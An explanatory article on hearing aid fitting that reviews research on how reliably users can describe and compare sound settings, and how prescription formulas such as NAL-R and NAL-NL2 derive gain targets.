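# What hearing aids show about learning perceptual preferences that users cannot put into words

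## What has to be learned when a hearing aid is fitted?

A hearing aid picks up sound with a microphone, processes it and plays it into the ear through a miniature loudspeaker. Most users have sensorineural hearing loss, which comes from damage to the inner ear or the nerve behind it. About 430 million people need rehabilitation for disabling hearing loss, according to *Deafness and hearing loss* (2026) by the World Health Organization (WHO). An audiologist, a clinician who specialises in hearing, usually "fits" the device by setting it for one person's ears and adjusting it after that person has worn it for a while. Nearly half of users say they are not satisfied, according to Tasnim, Ni and colleagues in *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification* (2024). They think a major reason is that standard settings take too little account of what each person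 wants to hear in places where listening is difficult.

Suppose a woman with new hearing aids is sitting in a noisy café with a friend. The friend's voice is loud enough but sounds wrong, and the best word the woman can find for it is "tinny". A week later she repeats the word to her audiologist, who has to turn it into changes to the hearing aids' settings.

### What the audiologist can change

Sound level is measured in decibels (dB), on a logarithmic scale. Ten more decibels means ten times the intensity and, to a normal ear, about twice the loudness. Merck Manuals' *Measurement of Loudness* lists a whisper at around 30 dB, ordinary conversation at 60 and a lawnmower at 90. Pitch depends on frequency, which is measured in hertz (Hz). A hearing aid splits sound into frequency bands and adjusts each one separately, like the bass and treble controls on a stereo but with more bands. Vowels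 have most of their energy in the low bands, while consonants such as "s" and "f" have theirs at several thousand hertz.

An audiogram shows a person's threshold, the softest tone they can hear, at each frequency. WHO treats thresholds of 20 dB or better in both ears as normal, and a loss of more than 35 dB in the better ear as disabling. The woman in the café might have a threshold of 25 dB at 500 Hz and 60 dB at 4,000 Hz. Such a slope is typical, and it means she hears the vowels but misses many consonants. The obvious remedy is gain, the number of decibels by which the hearing aid amplifies a sound. With 25 dB of gain at high frequencies, an "s" that arrives at 40 dB comes out at 65 dB, just above her threshold.

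Adding 25 dB to everything would not work, though, because hearing loss raises the quietest level a person can hear but leaves the loudest level they can tolerate roughly unchanged. *Assistive Hearing Technology for Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Spoken Language Learners* gives a healthy ear a range of about 120 dB. *Listening to Music Through Hearing Aids* gives a range of at least 95 to 100 dB, measured only up to the level where sound starts to become uncomfortable. If discomfort begins at 100 dB for the woman in the café, she has 40 dB left at 4,000 Hz, but speech spans 60 dB or more from the quietest talkers to the loudest.

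Compression addresses this problem by giving soft sounds more gain than loud ones, so that both are audible and comfortable. Moore (2026) works through the arithmetic in *Hearing Aids*. If the incoming sound rises from 50 to 80 dB and the output rises by only 15 dB, the compression ratio is 30 divided by 15, or 2. The gain could be 25 dB for the soft sound and 10 dB for the loud one. Someone also has to choose how quickly the gain changes. Fast compression raises the gain in the brief gaps between words, which makes the café noise louder. If compression is slow, the gain can take several seconds to recover from a burst of laughter at the next table, and the listener may miss a quiet remark in the meantime.

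Gain doesn't make the friend's voice stand out more from the background noise. That depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is how much louder the wanted sound is than the background, in dB. Speech at 65 dB against café noise at 61 dB gives an SNR of +4 dB, a typical value for noisy conversation according to *Listening efficiency in adult cochlear-implant users compared with normally-hearing controls*. A hearing aid that adds 20 dB to both raises them to 85 and 81 dB, but the SNR is still +4 dB. The SNR can easily be lower. In *Conversational speech levels and signal-to-noise ratios in realistic acoustic conditions* (Weisser and Buchholz, 2019), pairs of people talked while playing a cooperative game and listening to recorded everyday scenes. At a distance of one metre, the average SNR could turn negative once the background passed about 69 dB.

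The audiologist can use directional microphones and noise reduction to improve the SNR. A directional microphone favours sound from one direction, usually the front, which helps if the friend sits opposite but may hurt if she sits alongside. Noise reduction lowers the gain where noise seems to dominate. It does not always make speech easier to understand, and *Speech Perception in Noise*, a narrative review, links the benefit to the listening environment and the acoustic features of the signal.

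Several adjustments could address the complaint "tinny", and the audiologist cannot tell from the word alone which one to choose. Moore connects a tinny or thin sound with missing low frequencies. A common cause is the eartip, which often has a vent that lets low-frequency sound from the hearing aid leak out. The audiologist could raise the low-frequency gain, although an open eartip allows hardly any gain below 500 Hz. Lowering the high-frequency gain would restore the balance, but the woman would lose some consonants. A tighter eartip would keep the low frequencies in, and would also make the directional microphone and noise reduction more effective, because less unprocessed café noise would leak into her ear. But it would trap the sound of her own voice in her ear canal, and she might come back to complain that she sounds boomy.

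Even a simplified hearing aid has many possible settings. Six bands with ten levels of gain each make a million (10⁶) settings, and playing each for ten seconds would take 116 days. Most fitting software also lets the audiologist set gain separately for soft and loud input, which determines the compression ratio. That makes twelve numbers instead of six, and 10¹² settings. Tasnim and colleagues describe work on over-the-counter hearing aids (sold without a clinician) in which the space of settings had 24 dimensions. Neighbouring settings often sound alike, so nobody needs to try them all, but there are still far too many to search by trial and error in a half-hour appointment.

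Users' descriptions of problems are much coarser than these settings. *Hearing Aid Troubleshooting Based on Patients' Descriptions* (2003) collected 40 terms that patients frequently use for fitting problems. *An Ontology-Based Expert System Approach for Hearing Aid Fitting* breaks a complaint down into six characteristics, which gives 5,040 possible complaints. Even if every user applied that scheme precisely, which they do not, each complaint would cover an average of about 200 of the million settings.

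### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." In a standard example, people recognise a friend's face in a crowd at once but can't list the features they used.

Polanyi was writing about knowledge, much of it practical skill. A preference can be tacit in a similar sense, when it shows in a person's choices but the person cannot describe it. The preferences at issue in a hearing aid are also perceptual, so the user has to hear a sound to know whether she wants it. The woman in the café can't say in advance that she wants 4 dB more at 500 Hz, and if the audiologist offered her that in words, she wouldn't know whether to accept. *Employing the talk and tweak method*, in Hearing Review, describes two experienced users who knew what sounded normal to them and had tried in earnest to adapt to a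 new sound, but could give the clinician only "limited feedback".

"She can't say what she wants" covers at least three different situations, however, and they call for different responses.

The user may have a preference but lack the words for it. When she compares two settings, she picks the same one nearly every time, whichever comes first, but when the audiologist asks why, she says that it is "nicer". This is a tacit preference in the strict sense, and the audiologist can learn about it from her choices even though she can't describe it.

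The user may also be unable to hear the difference between two settings. *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech* raises the possibility that most of the adjustments clinicians make are not noticeable. In earlier work by the same researchers using steady noise, the smallest detectable increase was around 3 dB in an octave band (a band whose upper frequency is double its lower one). A user who compares two settings 1 dB apart will probably still give an answer because someone asked, but the answer will mean nothing. The audiologist then needs to try a larger step or accept that this setting doesn't matter much to this listener.

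Other users hear the difference between two settings clearly but have no settled preference. One might prefer the brighter sound at first and the duller one fifteen minutes later. She may like both equally, or she may be new to amplified sound and not yet know what she likes. Asking her more questions the same day is unlikely to help because she has no stable preference to find, so either setting will do for now.

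In principle, a clinician can tell these situations apart by playing the same pair of sounds several times in random order, asking on some trials which is better and on others only whether they differ. A listener who cannot hear the difference will be unable to tell whether the sounds differ, while one who hears it but has no settled preference will keep changing their answer about which is better. One person can easily be in all three situations at once, in different frequency bands.

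A preference that depends on the situation can also easily look unsettled when results are pooled across situations. Tasnim and colleagues describe an experiment in which 20 people with hearing loss compared a manufacturer's prescribed setting with a version that had less gain around 1,000 Hz. Preference was evenly split over all the sounds together, but the participants preferred the prescribed setting for soft speech and the reduced one in cafeteria noise.

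### Where the missing information can come from

Most fittings begin with a prescription, a formula that turns the audiogram into a target gain for each frequency band. The audiologist can check with a thin microphone in the ear canal that the device delivers this gain. The formulas are based on average data. As *Feasibility of hearing aid gain self-adjustment using speech recognition* points out, they give two people with the same thresholds the same gain, whatever else differs between them. Fine-tuning is supposed to account for those other differences. The user listens for a while, then comes back and reports. Taylor (2009), in *Listener Preferences and Trainable Hearing Aids*, calls this approach "complaint-driven" and observes that it assumes patients can explain accurately what they hear. They also need a good memory, since days or weeks may pass between a bad evening in a café and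 the next appointment. The audiologist then has no standard procedure for responding to the report, because the field has not agreed on one.

With self-adjustment, the user doesn't have to describe what she hears. She changes the sound directly, with a control or an app, while sitting in the café, and stops when it sounds right. She doesn't need to know which band she is changing. The Goldilocks software, one of the systems in *Effectiveness of a Self-Fitting Tool for User-Driven Fitting of Hearing Aids*, offers controls for fullness, loudness and crispness, so she searches a small part of the million settings by ear. According to *Is the outcome of fitting hearing aids to adults affected*, the protocol for a systematic review, a user in control may reach something better than a prescription that suits the average person with her audiogram, but she may also adjust imprecisely, or have a device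 with too little range, and end up worse off than if a clinician had done it.

The remaining possibility is for an algorithm to infer the preference from what the user does. In a paired comparison, she hears two settings and says which is better. The algorithm then revises its estimate of how much she likes each setting, including those she hasn't heard, and selects the next pair. One method that Tasnim and colleagues review treats the user's perception as an "unobserved internal response function", a hidden curve that the algorithm reconstructs from her answers. In theory, twenty yes-or-no answers could single out one setting in a million (2²⁰ is slightly more than a million). This assumes that each question splits the remaining candidates exactly in half and that the user never makes a mistake, so real numbers will differ. A trainable hearing aid works from adjustments instead of comparisons.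 It stores the settings the user selects along with a classification of the surroundings, and gradually changes its own settings to match.

### A goal that shows only in choices

Engineers normally build a learning system around a quantity they can define and measure, such as the share of words a speech recogniser gets right. For the woman in the café, the quantity is how good the sound is to her, which neither she nor anyone else can write down. Any assistive AI, meaning a system that acts on a person's behalf, faces the same problem when the person's preference is tacit. It can learn what the person wants only from their choices, and those are noisy. The woman may press the wrong button or lose patience, or the café may fill up between one comparison and the next. If she chooses setting B three times in a row, she may strongly prefer it, but the result could also be chance, since three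 coin tosses all land the same way one time in four.

Hearing aid researchers have already used a standard machine learning approach to this problem. In a study that Tasnim and colleagues review, users compared pairs of sounds with different compression, and a neural network learned from their answers to predict which sound a user would prefer. Those predictions then served as the reward for another learning algorithm, which set the compression. Chatbot developers use much the same approach when they train a model on people's choices between two answers. Hearing aids are easier to study because their settings are few and physical, an engineer can measure their output to the decibel, and a researcher can test how many words a user understands without asking what she likes.

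## What can users reliably report about the sound they want?

When a patient says that a hearing aid sounds "tinny", most audiologists have a rule of thumb for what to change. To collect such rules for *Hearing Aid Troubleshooting Based on Patients' Descriptions*, Jenstad, Van Tasell and Ewert asked 24 fitting experts how they would respond to each of 40 complaints. The experts largely agreed, and their answers could be grouped under ten underlying problems, such as too much low-frequency gain. For "not clear", their preferred remedy was more high-frequency gain, followed by less high-frequency compression and then more overall gain.

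Many manufacturers have based the automatic assistants in their fitting software on these rules, according to *The perceptual limitations of troubleshooting hearing-aids based on patients' descriptions* (Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer, 2020). But experts can agree on what adjustment to make when a patient says "hollow" even if patients mean different things by the word. So Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer tested the words with hearing aid users.

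### Describing a sound

Thirty-two adults aged 51 to 75, with a median of 9.5 years' experience with hearing aids, took part. Each listener heard a short sentence, such as "they had a lovely day", twice over headphones. One version had the listener's usual or prescribed gain. The other had 4, 8 or 12 dB more or less gain in a low band (500 Hz and below), a middle band (1,000 to 2,000 Hz) or a high band (4,000 Hz and above). The listener said whether the second version was better, worse or no different. Those who answered "better" or "worse" then picked the best description of the change: "unclear", "muffled", "hollow", "in a barrel, tunnel, well", "sharp", "tinny" or none of these. Each listener judged each of the 18 changes ten times, plus 30 identical pairs, for a total of 210 comparisons.

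To compare the listeners with one another, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how far people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the proportion of pairs of listeners who gave the same answer, and Pₑ is the proportion who would match by chance, given how common each answer was. Kappa is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa for preferences was 0.25. If 40% of pairs would match by chance, for example, this would mean that 55% did match. For descriptions, kappa was only 0.01, so knowing which word one listener used for a change barely helped predict which word another would use. Treating related words, such as "sharp" and "tinny", as synonyms raised it only to 0.02.

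The listeners agreed most about losing low frequencies, and 94% of them reliably judged a 12 dB cut in the low band to be worse. They were more divided about a 12 dB increase in the same band, which half reliably preferred and a quarter reliably disliked.

Listeners' preferences were also more consistent than their descriptions. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer counted a listener's preference about a change as reliable if at least seven of the ten answers were identical. On average, listeners gave reliable preferences for 65% of the changes and reliable descriptions for 46%. The threshold for descriptions was lower because there were more possible answers, so four matching descriptions out of nine could be enough. Experience with hearing aids did not predict the reliability of either preferences or descriptions, and the listeners with the most reliable preferences were not the ones with the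 most reliable descriptions.

The 65% includes changes that listeners reliably found unimportant, because "no different" counted as an answer. For instance, all 32 listeners were reliable about a 4 dB cut in the high band because they kept saying it made no difference. They were least reliable about an 8 dB cut in the middle band, where 72% gave mixed answers.

Some words were more useful than others. When an increase in the middle or high band made a sentence worse, listeners called it "sharp" or "tinny" 70% of the time. They used the same two words for 28% of the low-band cuts they disliked. This fits the experts' rules, which connect "tinny" mainly with too much high-frequency gain. If the woman in the café uses "tinny" as these listeners did, her audiologist can infer that the high frequencies are too strong relative to the low ones, but still can't tell whether to reduce the high frequencies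 or raise the low ones.

"Muffled" and "unclear" were much less specific. They were the most common complaints after a cut in any of the three bands, so the experts' usual remedy of raising the high frequencies would often have adjusted the wrong band. The experts attribute "hollow" and "in a barrel, tunnel, well" to too much low-frequency gain, but listeners mostly used these words when there was too little, so reducing it further would have made the problem worse. The evidence on these words is weak, however, because listeners rarely chose them and one person gave a third of the "barrel" answers.

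Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer's experiment may understate how reliably listeners can describe sound. Listeners had to choose one word from a short list after hearing a sentence that lasted less than two seconds on average. In an earlier experiment, Sabin and colleagues (2011) let ten listeners rate several words and replay the sentences. Their answers were closer to the experts' rules, although two of them used "hollow" for opposite changes. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer also changed only the gain, whereas the experts' first remedy for "in a barrel" is a larger vent in the eartip. Words also seem to work better for coarse differences. Gabrielsson and colleagues (1990) found that listeners agreed closely when they described just four versions of a sound, three of which had a 9 dB boost in one part of the spectrum.

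Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer advise clinicians to ask for more than one word before they change anything. A clinician writing in Hearing Review did much the same with two hard-to-satisfy patients. One, an engineer and musician, said enough for the clinician to set up comparisons with recorded speech and music, which led to settings he liked much better. The other, a woman of 90, could say little more than "Something isn't connecting," and no change to the settings helped. The clinician then noticed that the woman was judging each setting partly by the sound of her own voice, concluded that her earmoulds were the likely cause, and ordered new ones. Neither patient's words pointed to a particular setting, but the musician's were a useful starting point for a listening test.

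### How large a change has to be

A listening test is useful only if the listener can hear the change. The smallest change that a listener can reliably detect is called the just-noticeable difference. In *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech*, 41 hearing aid users heard pairs of sentences and said only whether the two were the same or different. The median just-noticeable difference for an increase in gain was 3.7 dB in the low band, 3.8 dB in the middle band and 6.8 dB in the high band.

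The smallest increase listeners could notice depended on how much of the sound changed. They noticed an increase of 2 dB across all frequencies, but an increase in a single octave had to be more than 6 dB, or nearly 10 dB around 4,000 Hz. Changes are harder to hear in speech than in steady noise because speech has energy in any one band only now and then, so a short sentence offers few chances to notice them. Listeners also differed a great deal, and about a quarter could not detect an increase of 5 dB in the low or middle band.

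Listeners can notice a change in sound without finding it better or worse. The preference threshold is the smallest change that makes a listener call the sound better or worse, and Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer set it at the point where a listener did so 55% of the time instead of answering "no different". For the 32 listeners in their experiment, all of whom had also done the same-or-different test, the median preference thresholds for increases were 5.3, 6.3 and 9.0 dB in the low, middle and high bands, about 2 dB more than they needed to notice a change. Cuts had to be larger in the middle and high bands, at 8.1 and 12.0 dB. People who could detect small changes did not reliably have low preference thresholds, so an audiologist could not predict one threshold from the other.

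People need an even larger difference before they act. McShefferty, Whitmer and Akeroyd (2016) changed the SNR of speech instead of the gain. Listeners could judge the speech better or worse after a change of about 3 dB, but they would go to a clinic only for a change of 6 to 8 dB. A user who never complains may therefore still have a preference that would show up in a direct comparison.

Suppose the audiologist adds 3 dB to the low band and asks the woman from the café, "Is that better?" The change is smaller than the median just-noticeable difference and little more than half the median preference threshold. Her answer may depend on how the audiologist said the sentence, or on her expectation that an adjustment should help. When listeners in the experiment could answer "no different", they did so 94% of the time if nothing had changed, but an audiologist who asks only whether the sound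 is better or worse doesn't offer that option.

A change of 2 or 3 dB can still be worth making. It may lift a consonant above the user's threshold even if she doesn't notice, and three changes of 3 dB in the same direction add up to 9 dB. But the audiologist has to justify the change with a measurement or a speech test, because the user's opinion of it carries almost no information. *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech* recommends starting with large adjustments that the user can react to, then making smaller ones if needed.

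This insensitivity also makes it easier to search for a good setting. If three bands each have a range of 20 dB, steps of 1 dB give 21³ = 9,261 possible settings. Steps as large as the median preference thresholds give four levels in the low band, four in the middle and three in the high band, or 48 settings. An audiologist or algorithm that tests only those 48 skips many settings, but a typical listener could rank few of the skipped ones after hearing a short sentence.

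A longer sample helps up to a point. In *The effect of stimulus duration on preferences for gain adjustments*, Whitmer, Caswell-Midwinter and Naylor (2021) played 29 adults pairs of consecutive passages from a Sherlock Holmes story, each 2, 4 or 6 seconds long. The second passage in each pair had 6 or 12 dB more or less gain in one frequency band, or no change. Most of the listeners had taken part in the earlier experiment.

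| Increase in gain | Just-noticeable difference, short sentences | Preference threshold, short sentences | Preference threshold, 2 s | Preference threshold, 4 s | Preference threshold, 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low band | 3.7 dB | 5.3 dB | 5.5 dB | 3.9 dB | 3.0 dB |
| Middle band | 3.8 dB | 6.3 dB | 6.0 dB | 4.7 dB | 4.2 dB |
| High band | 6.8 dB | 9.0 dB | 9.4 dB | 7.8 dB | 6.5 dB |

The values for short sentences are medians, and the values for timed passages are means. With 6 seconds of speech, the preference thresholds for increases fell to roughly the just-noticeable differences for short sentences. Cuts remained harder to judge, and even at 6 seconds, a cut in the high band had to be 11.6 dB before listeners had a preference.

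Most of the benefit of longer samples came between 2 and 4 seconds. Agreement between listeners rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.50, and the proportion of changes on which a typical listener was reliable rose from 67% to 75%. Both then levelled off. These kappas are higher than the 0.25 in the earlier experiment, but the smallest change was now 6 dB instead of 4 dB, and listeners agree more easily about larger changes. Listeners with lower working-memory scores gained most from longer samples. The practical advice for audiologists is to say more than "how's that sound?" after an adjustment, although several seconds of speech will not make reports about a 2 dB change reliable.

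### Making the same choice again

Once a change is large enough for the user to have an opinion, the audiologist needs to know whether the user would give the same opinion again. Researchers usually test this with paired comparisons, a method about half a century old in hearing aid research. Tasnim and colleagues attribute its popularity to its simplicity and its low demand on auditory memory. The user only has to remember one sound while listening to another.

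Walravens, Keidser and Hickson (2020), in *Consistency of Hearing Aid Setting Preference in Simulated Real-World Environments*, ran the test in surroundings closer to daily life. Their 52 participants, aged 63 to 88 with normal to moderately impaired hearing, sat in a ring of 16 loudspeakers and wore a laboratory hearing aid. They listened to traffic noise alone, one person talking in traffic at an SNR of +5 dB, and two people talking in a café at +5 and at 0 dB. In each environment they switched between two settings as often as they liked, then chose one.

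The two settings differed in overall gain, in slope (the balance between low and high frequencies) or in whether the microphone was directional. The differences in gain and slope were either small (about 3 dB) or large (about 6 dB). Participants compared each pair ten times, and a preference counted as consistent if they chose the same setting at least nine times.

On average, participants were consistent on 78% of the comparisons in traffic noise but only 38% in the harder café. They also took longer over each vote in the café, 24.5 seconds compared with 14.7 in traffic. The traffic recording contained no speech, so participants had little to judge except comfort. In a café the SNR changes from moment to moment, so a participant may hear setting A during a clear remark and setting B during a burst of background chatter. A participant may also vote for comfort on one trial and for clarity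 on the next. A single choice is therefore least informative in the noisy café, where the woman with the "tinny" hearing aid most wants help.

The number of comparisons on which a participant had a consistent preference ranged from 3 to 17 out of 19. Walravens and colleagues examined nine measures of hearing, cognition and personality, including the audiogram, the ability to detect small differences in level, and working memory, but none predicted who would be consistent. The same people weren't always consistent, either. In each of the three easier environments, about 40 participants had a consistent preference about the large difference in slope, but only 24 had one in all three. An audiologist therefore can't tell from a patient's file how much weight to give the patient's answers, and has to repeat some of the questions to find out.

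Consistency also depended on the size and type of the difference. Thirty participants were consistent on at least 80% of the large differences, but only five were that consistent on the small ones. In traffic noise, most participants had a consistent preference when overall gain differed by 3 dB, but only 54% did when the slope differed by the same amount on average. Walravens and colleagues think this is because people can hear a difference without caring about it. The difference in slope may also have been harder to hear, since listeners need a larger change to notice it in one part of the spectrum than across all of it.

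An older experiment by Keidser, Dillon and Convery (2008) more clearly separates hearing a difference from having a preference. They asked 12 people with hearing loss to choose between slopes that differed by 1 to 10 dB and to rate how different they sounded. Ten of the 12 gave higher ratings to larger differences, so they could evidently hear them. Only three could consistently pick a favourite in most conditions. In 77% of all comparisons, fewer than nine in ten choices matched.

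Other researchers have found much steadier preferences. Reinten, de Ronde-Brons and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Listener Preference for Strength of Single-Microphone Noise-Reduction*, asked 12 people with hearing loss to compare 12 versions of noisy speech, each against all the others, in three rounds. They measured agreement between rounds with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if a listener ranks the versions identically every time and averages about 0.33 if the three rankings are unrelated. Eleven of the 12 listeners scored between 0.78 and 0.95, and the other scored 0.63. Listeners also made few circular choices, in which they preferred A to B and B to C but C to A.

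| Study | What differed between the sounds | What counted as consistent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keidser, Dillon and Convery | Slope, by 1 to 10 dB | Same choice 9 times in 10 | 23% of cases |
| Walravens and colleagues | Overall gain or slope, by about 3 or 6 dB, or microphone mode | Same choice 9 times in 10 | 78% in traffic noise, 38% in the harder café |
| Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer | Gain in one band, by 4, 8 or 12 dB | Same answer 7 times in 10, with "no different" allowed | 65% of changes |
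| Whitmer and colleagues | Gain in one band, by 6 or 12 dB | Same answer 7 times in 10, with "no different" allowed | 67% with 2 seconds of speech, 75% with 4 or 6 |
| Reinten and colleagues | Noise, distortion or both, in steps of 6 dB of noise reduction | Similar rankings in three rounds | Coefficient of 0.63 to 0.95 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the criterion. A listener who has a real preference and picks the better setting 80% of the time has less than a 40% chance of picking it at least nine times in ten, so a test that requires nine will usually classify her as inconsistent. If eight were enough, she would pass about two-thirds of the time. When Walravens and colleagues applied the looser standard to their own data, the median number of consistent preferences rose from 11 to 14 out of 19. But the looser standard also passes more people who are guessing. Someone who chooses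 at random between two settings has an 11% chance of picking the same one at least eight times in ten, compared with a 2% chance of picking it at least nine times.

How reliable listeners appear also depends on the task and the measure. Walravens and colleagues made participants choose even if they liked both settings equally, so an indifferent listener will look inconsistent. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer let listeners say "no different", and counted them as reliable if they kept saying it. Kendall's coefficient compares whole rankings, so a listener who sometimes swaps her fourth and fifth choices will still score highly.

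The size of the differences between sounds probably explains much of the rest. Some of the sounds that Reinten and colleagues used had less noise but no distortion, which a real hearing aid cannot deliver, and listeners could easily prefer these. Their estimated preferences for realistic noise reduction were only about a tenth as strong, so the easy pairs may account for much of the high overall agreement. All three rounds also took place in one visit with steady background noise, so the result is weak evidence about preferences in a busy café or the following week.

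Users are still inconsistent when they adjust the gain themselves. *Feasibility of hearing aid gain self-adjustment using speech recognition* reports that when people did this twice in one session, their two settings differed by about 5 to 7 dB on average.

### How many times to ask

An audiologist can compensate for noisy answers by repeating the question and going with the majority. Suppose the woman really does like setting B more than setting A, but picks it only 7 times in 10. If the audiologist asks once, the answer will be wrong 30% of the time. With five comparisons, the majority is right if she picks B three, four or five times:

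10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

So the majority is right about 84% of the time after five comparisons, about 92% after 11, and about 97% after 21. Each further gain in accuracy takes more comparisons than the one before. In a series of five, the audiologist can stop as soon as the user has chosen one setting three times. This gives the same result and takes 3.9 comparisons on average.

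The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on how consistent the user is. If she picks B 90% of the time, the majority of five comparisons will be right 99% of the time. If she picks it only 55% of the time, even the majority of 11 will be right just 63% of the time. If she is inconsistent because she likes the two settings almost equally, a mistake matters little and the audiologist can move on. But if the café makes the settings hard to compare, the choice could still matter a good deal. An easier listening test, with a longer sample or a larger difference between the settings, may then be more useful than ten more comparisons.

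The calculation also assumes that each answer is independent and that her preference stays the same. Repetition cancels random errors but not systematic ones. If she tends to choose whichever sound comes second, the audiologist has to vary the order. If she tends to choose the louder one, the audiologist has to match the loudness, or the eleven comparisons will show only that she prefers louder sound. If she tires after twenty minutes, her later answers may be less reliable.

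Time is the main constraint. At 24.5 seconds per vote, the average in the harder café, 11 comparisons of one pair of settings take four and a half minutes. A half-hour appointment would fit about six pairs, with no time for anything else. An audiologist could use them to test large differences that the user is likely to hear, but could not work through all the bands in small steps.

A short test can be enough when there are only a few options. In *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners*, Houben, Reinten and colleagues (2023) had 30 people, 20 of them with hearing loss, compare ten strengths of noise reduction. Two more people quit early because they could hear no difference. After 180 comparisons each, the listeners fell into three groups, preferring no noise reduction, a moderate amount or a strong amount. The audiogram only roughly predicted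 a listener's group, since each group included at least one person with moderate hearing loss.

The researchers then simulated a shorter test by drawing random subsets of each listener's answers. For most of the listeners who preferred either no noise reduction or a strong amount, 10 to 20 comparisons were enough to identify the right group almost every time. Many in the moderate group needed more, and for five listeners the simulated test never reached even a 50% chance of being right. A real test might do somewhat worse, because the simulation reused the answers that had defined the groups. Houben and colleagues suggest doing about 15 comparisons in the clinic, which would take five to ten minutes, and using the middle setting for anyone whose answers remain inconclusive.

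## How do clinicians' targets choose a sound for the user?

Houben and colleagues would give a medium amount of noise reduction to anyone whose answers stay inconclusive. Audiologists do something similar with gain, but they do it for everyone, before the user has heard anything. A prescription gives the woman from the café the gains that should suit the average person with her audiogram. Her own preferences haven't affected these gains yet, but the researchers who wrote the formulas based them partly on what thousands of earlier users chose.

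Almufarrij, Dillon and Munro (2021) describe a much cruder rule from the early 1940s, which gave one decibel of gain for every decibel of hearing loss. For someone with a 60 dB loss at 4,000 Hz, the rule would amplify a 50 dB sound to 110 dB, well above the level the woman finds uncomfortable. Sam Lybarger then proposed half as much gain, and later researchers stayed close to his figure.

### A formula built on users' choices

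Some clinicians told Denis Byrne, who worked at Australia's government-funded National Acoustic Laboratories (NAL), that their experience beat any formula. Byrne replied that nobody else can use or test a rule that its owner hasn't written down, according to the memorial lecture *The Research of Denis Byrne at NAL* (AudiologyOnline, 2001).

His first formula, published in 1976, was meant to make every frequency band of speech equally loud. He reasoned that if one band dominated, users would turn down the volume and lose the others. He based the overall gain on what several thousand patients used, which rose by 0.46 dB for each decibel of hearing loss.

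Byrne later tested the formula against five alternatives. Listeners compared them in pairs, in quiet and in noise, for intelligibility and pleasantness. They preferred the versions that brought each band of speech to a level they had found comfortable. This supported Byrne's aim, but his formula had not achieved it. He therefore plotted the slope of each listener's favourite setting against the slope of their audiogram. The best ratio of the first slope to the second lay between 0.25 and 0.35 and averaged 0.31.

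The revised formula, NAL-R (1986), combines the two findings:

gain = X + 0.31 × threshold + k

X = 0.05 × (threshold at 500 Hz + threshold at 1,000 Hz + threshold at 2,000 Hz)

The constant k is −8 dB at 500 Hz, +1 at 1,000, −1 at 2,000 and −2 at 4,000. It is lowest at 500 Hz because speech already has most of its energy in the low frequencies. ManualsOnline's *Fitting Formula Tables*, from the manual of a hearing aid test system, lists these constants for NAL-RP, a later version of the formula that differs only for severe and profound hearing losses.

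If a man has thresholds of 30, 40, 50 and 60 dB at the four frequencies, X is 0.05 × (30 + 40 + 50) = 6 dB.

| Frequency | Threshold | X | 0.31 × threshold | k | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | 30 dB | 6.0 | 9.3 | −8 | 7.3 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 40 dB | 6.0 | 12.4 | +1 | 19.4 dB |
| 2,000 Hz | 50 dB | 6.0 | 15.5 | −1 | 20.5 dB |
| 4,000 Hz | 60 dB | 6.0 | 18.6 | −2 | 22.6 dB |

An "s" that arrives at 40 dB comes out at nearly 63 dB, just above his threshold. If his hearing were 10 dB worse at every frequency, X would rise by 1.5 dB and the next term by 3.1 dB, for a total of 4.6 dB, the increase Byrne's patients would have used. If it were 10 dB worse at 4,000 Hz alone, the gain there would rise by only 3.1 dB.

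Byrne then tested NAL-R against four versions with more or less bass and more or less treble, all equally loud so that listeners couldn't just pick the loudest. Listeners strongly preferred NAL-R to all but the version with less treble, which a sizeable minority chose. According to another article on AudiologyOnline, up to 20% of people may prefer an alternative to NAL-R. Byrne told clinicians to run the same kind of paired comparison whenever a client complained about sound quality.

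### Intelligibility on a loudness budget

Hearing aids with compression need separate targets for soft and loud sounds, but most of Byrne's evidence came from speech at ordinary levels. NAL therefore calculated the targets for NAL-NL1 (1999) and NAL-NL2 (2011) from a model of hearing. Keidser and Dillon (2012), in *Siemens Expert Series*, write that the hearing aid has a fixed "loudness budget", which the formula should use at the frequencies that help most with understanding speech.

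The calculation begins with one audiogram and speech at one level, say 65 dB. A computer applies arbitrary gains, predicts how much of the amplified speech the person would understand, and adjusts the gain in each band to improve the prediction. On its own, this would make everything loud, so a second calculation predicts how loud the amplified speech would seem to the person with hearing loss and compares it with how loud the unamplified speech would seem to someone with normal hearing. If the amplified speech would seem louder, the computer lowers the gain in all bands. The two calculations run together until the gains stop changing.

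The prediction of understanding uses the speech intelligibility index (SII):

SII = Σ AᵢIᵢ

In each band i, speech varies over a range of about 30 dB. Aᵢ is the fraction of that range the listener can hear, and Iᵢ is the importance of the band for understanding speech. If 15 of the 30 dB are audible in a band with an importance of 0.2, the band adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the index. With a total of 0.3, a listener might score 80% correct on sentences but only 35% on nonsense syllables, because people can guess what they miss in a sentence.

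The standard index overestimates how much information people with severe hearing loss get from sound, because a damaged ear extracts less information even from sound it can detect. NAL measured this reduction by testing 20 people with normal hearing and 55 with hearing loss. People with a threshold of 66 dB could use about half the information, and those with profound loss could use only 10 to 20%. Gain at a badly damaged frequency therefore adds loudness but little usable information, and NAL-NL2 takes this into account. NAL repeated the calculation for many audiograms and sound levels, then trained a neural network on the results so that fitting software could produce targets for any other audiogram.

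None of this involves asking users anything, but the first of the four assumptions behind NAL-NL1 was that people prefer whatever makes speech most intelligible. Keidser and Dillon acknowledge that people also want natural sound and a pleasant tone, but say "we do not really know how to quantify" such qualities. The assumption leaves out most of what the woman in the café means by "tinny".

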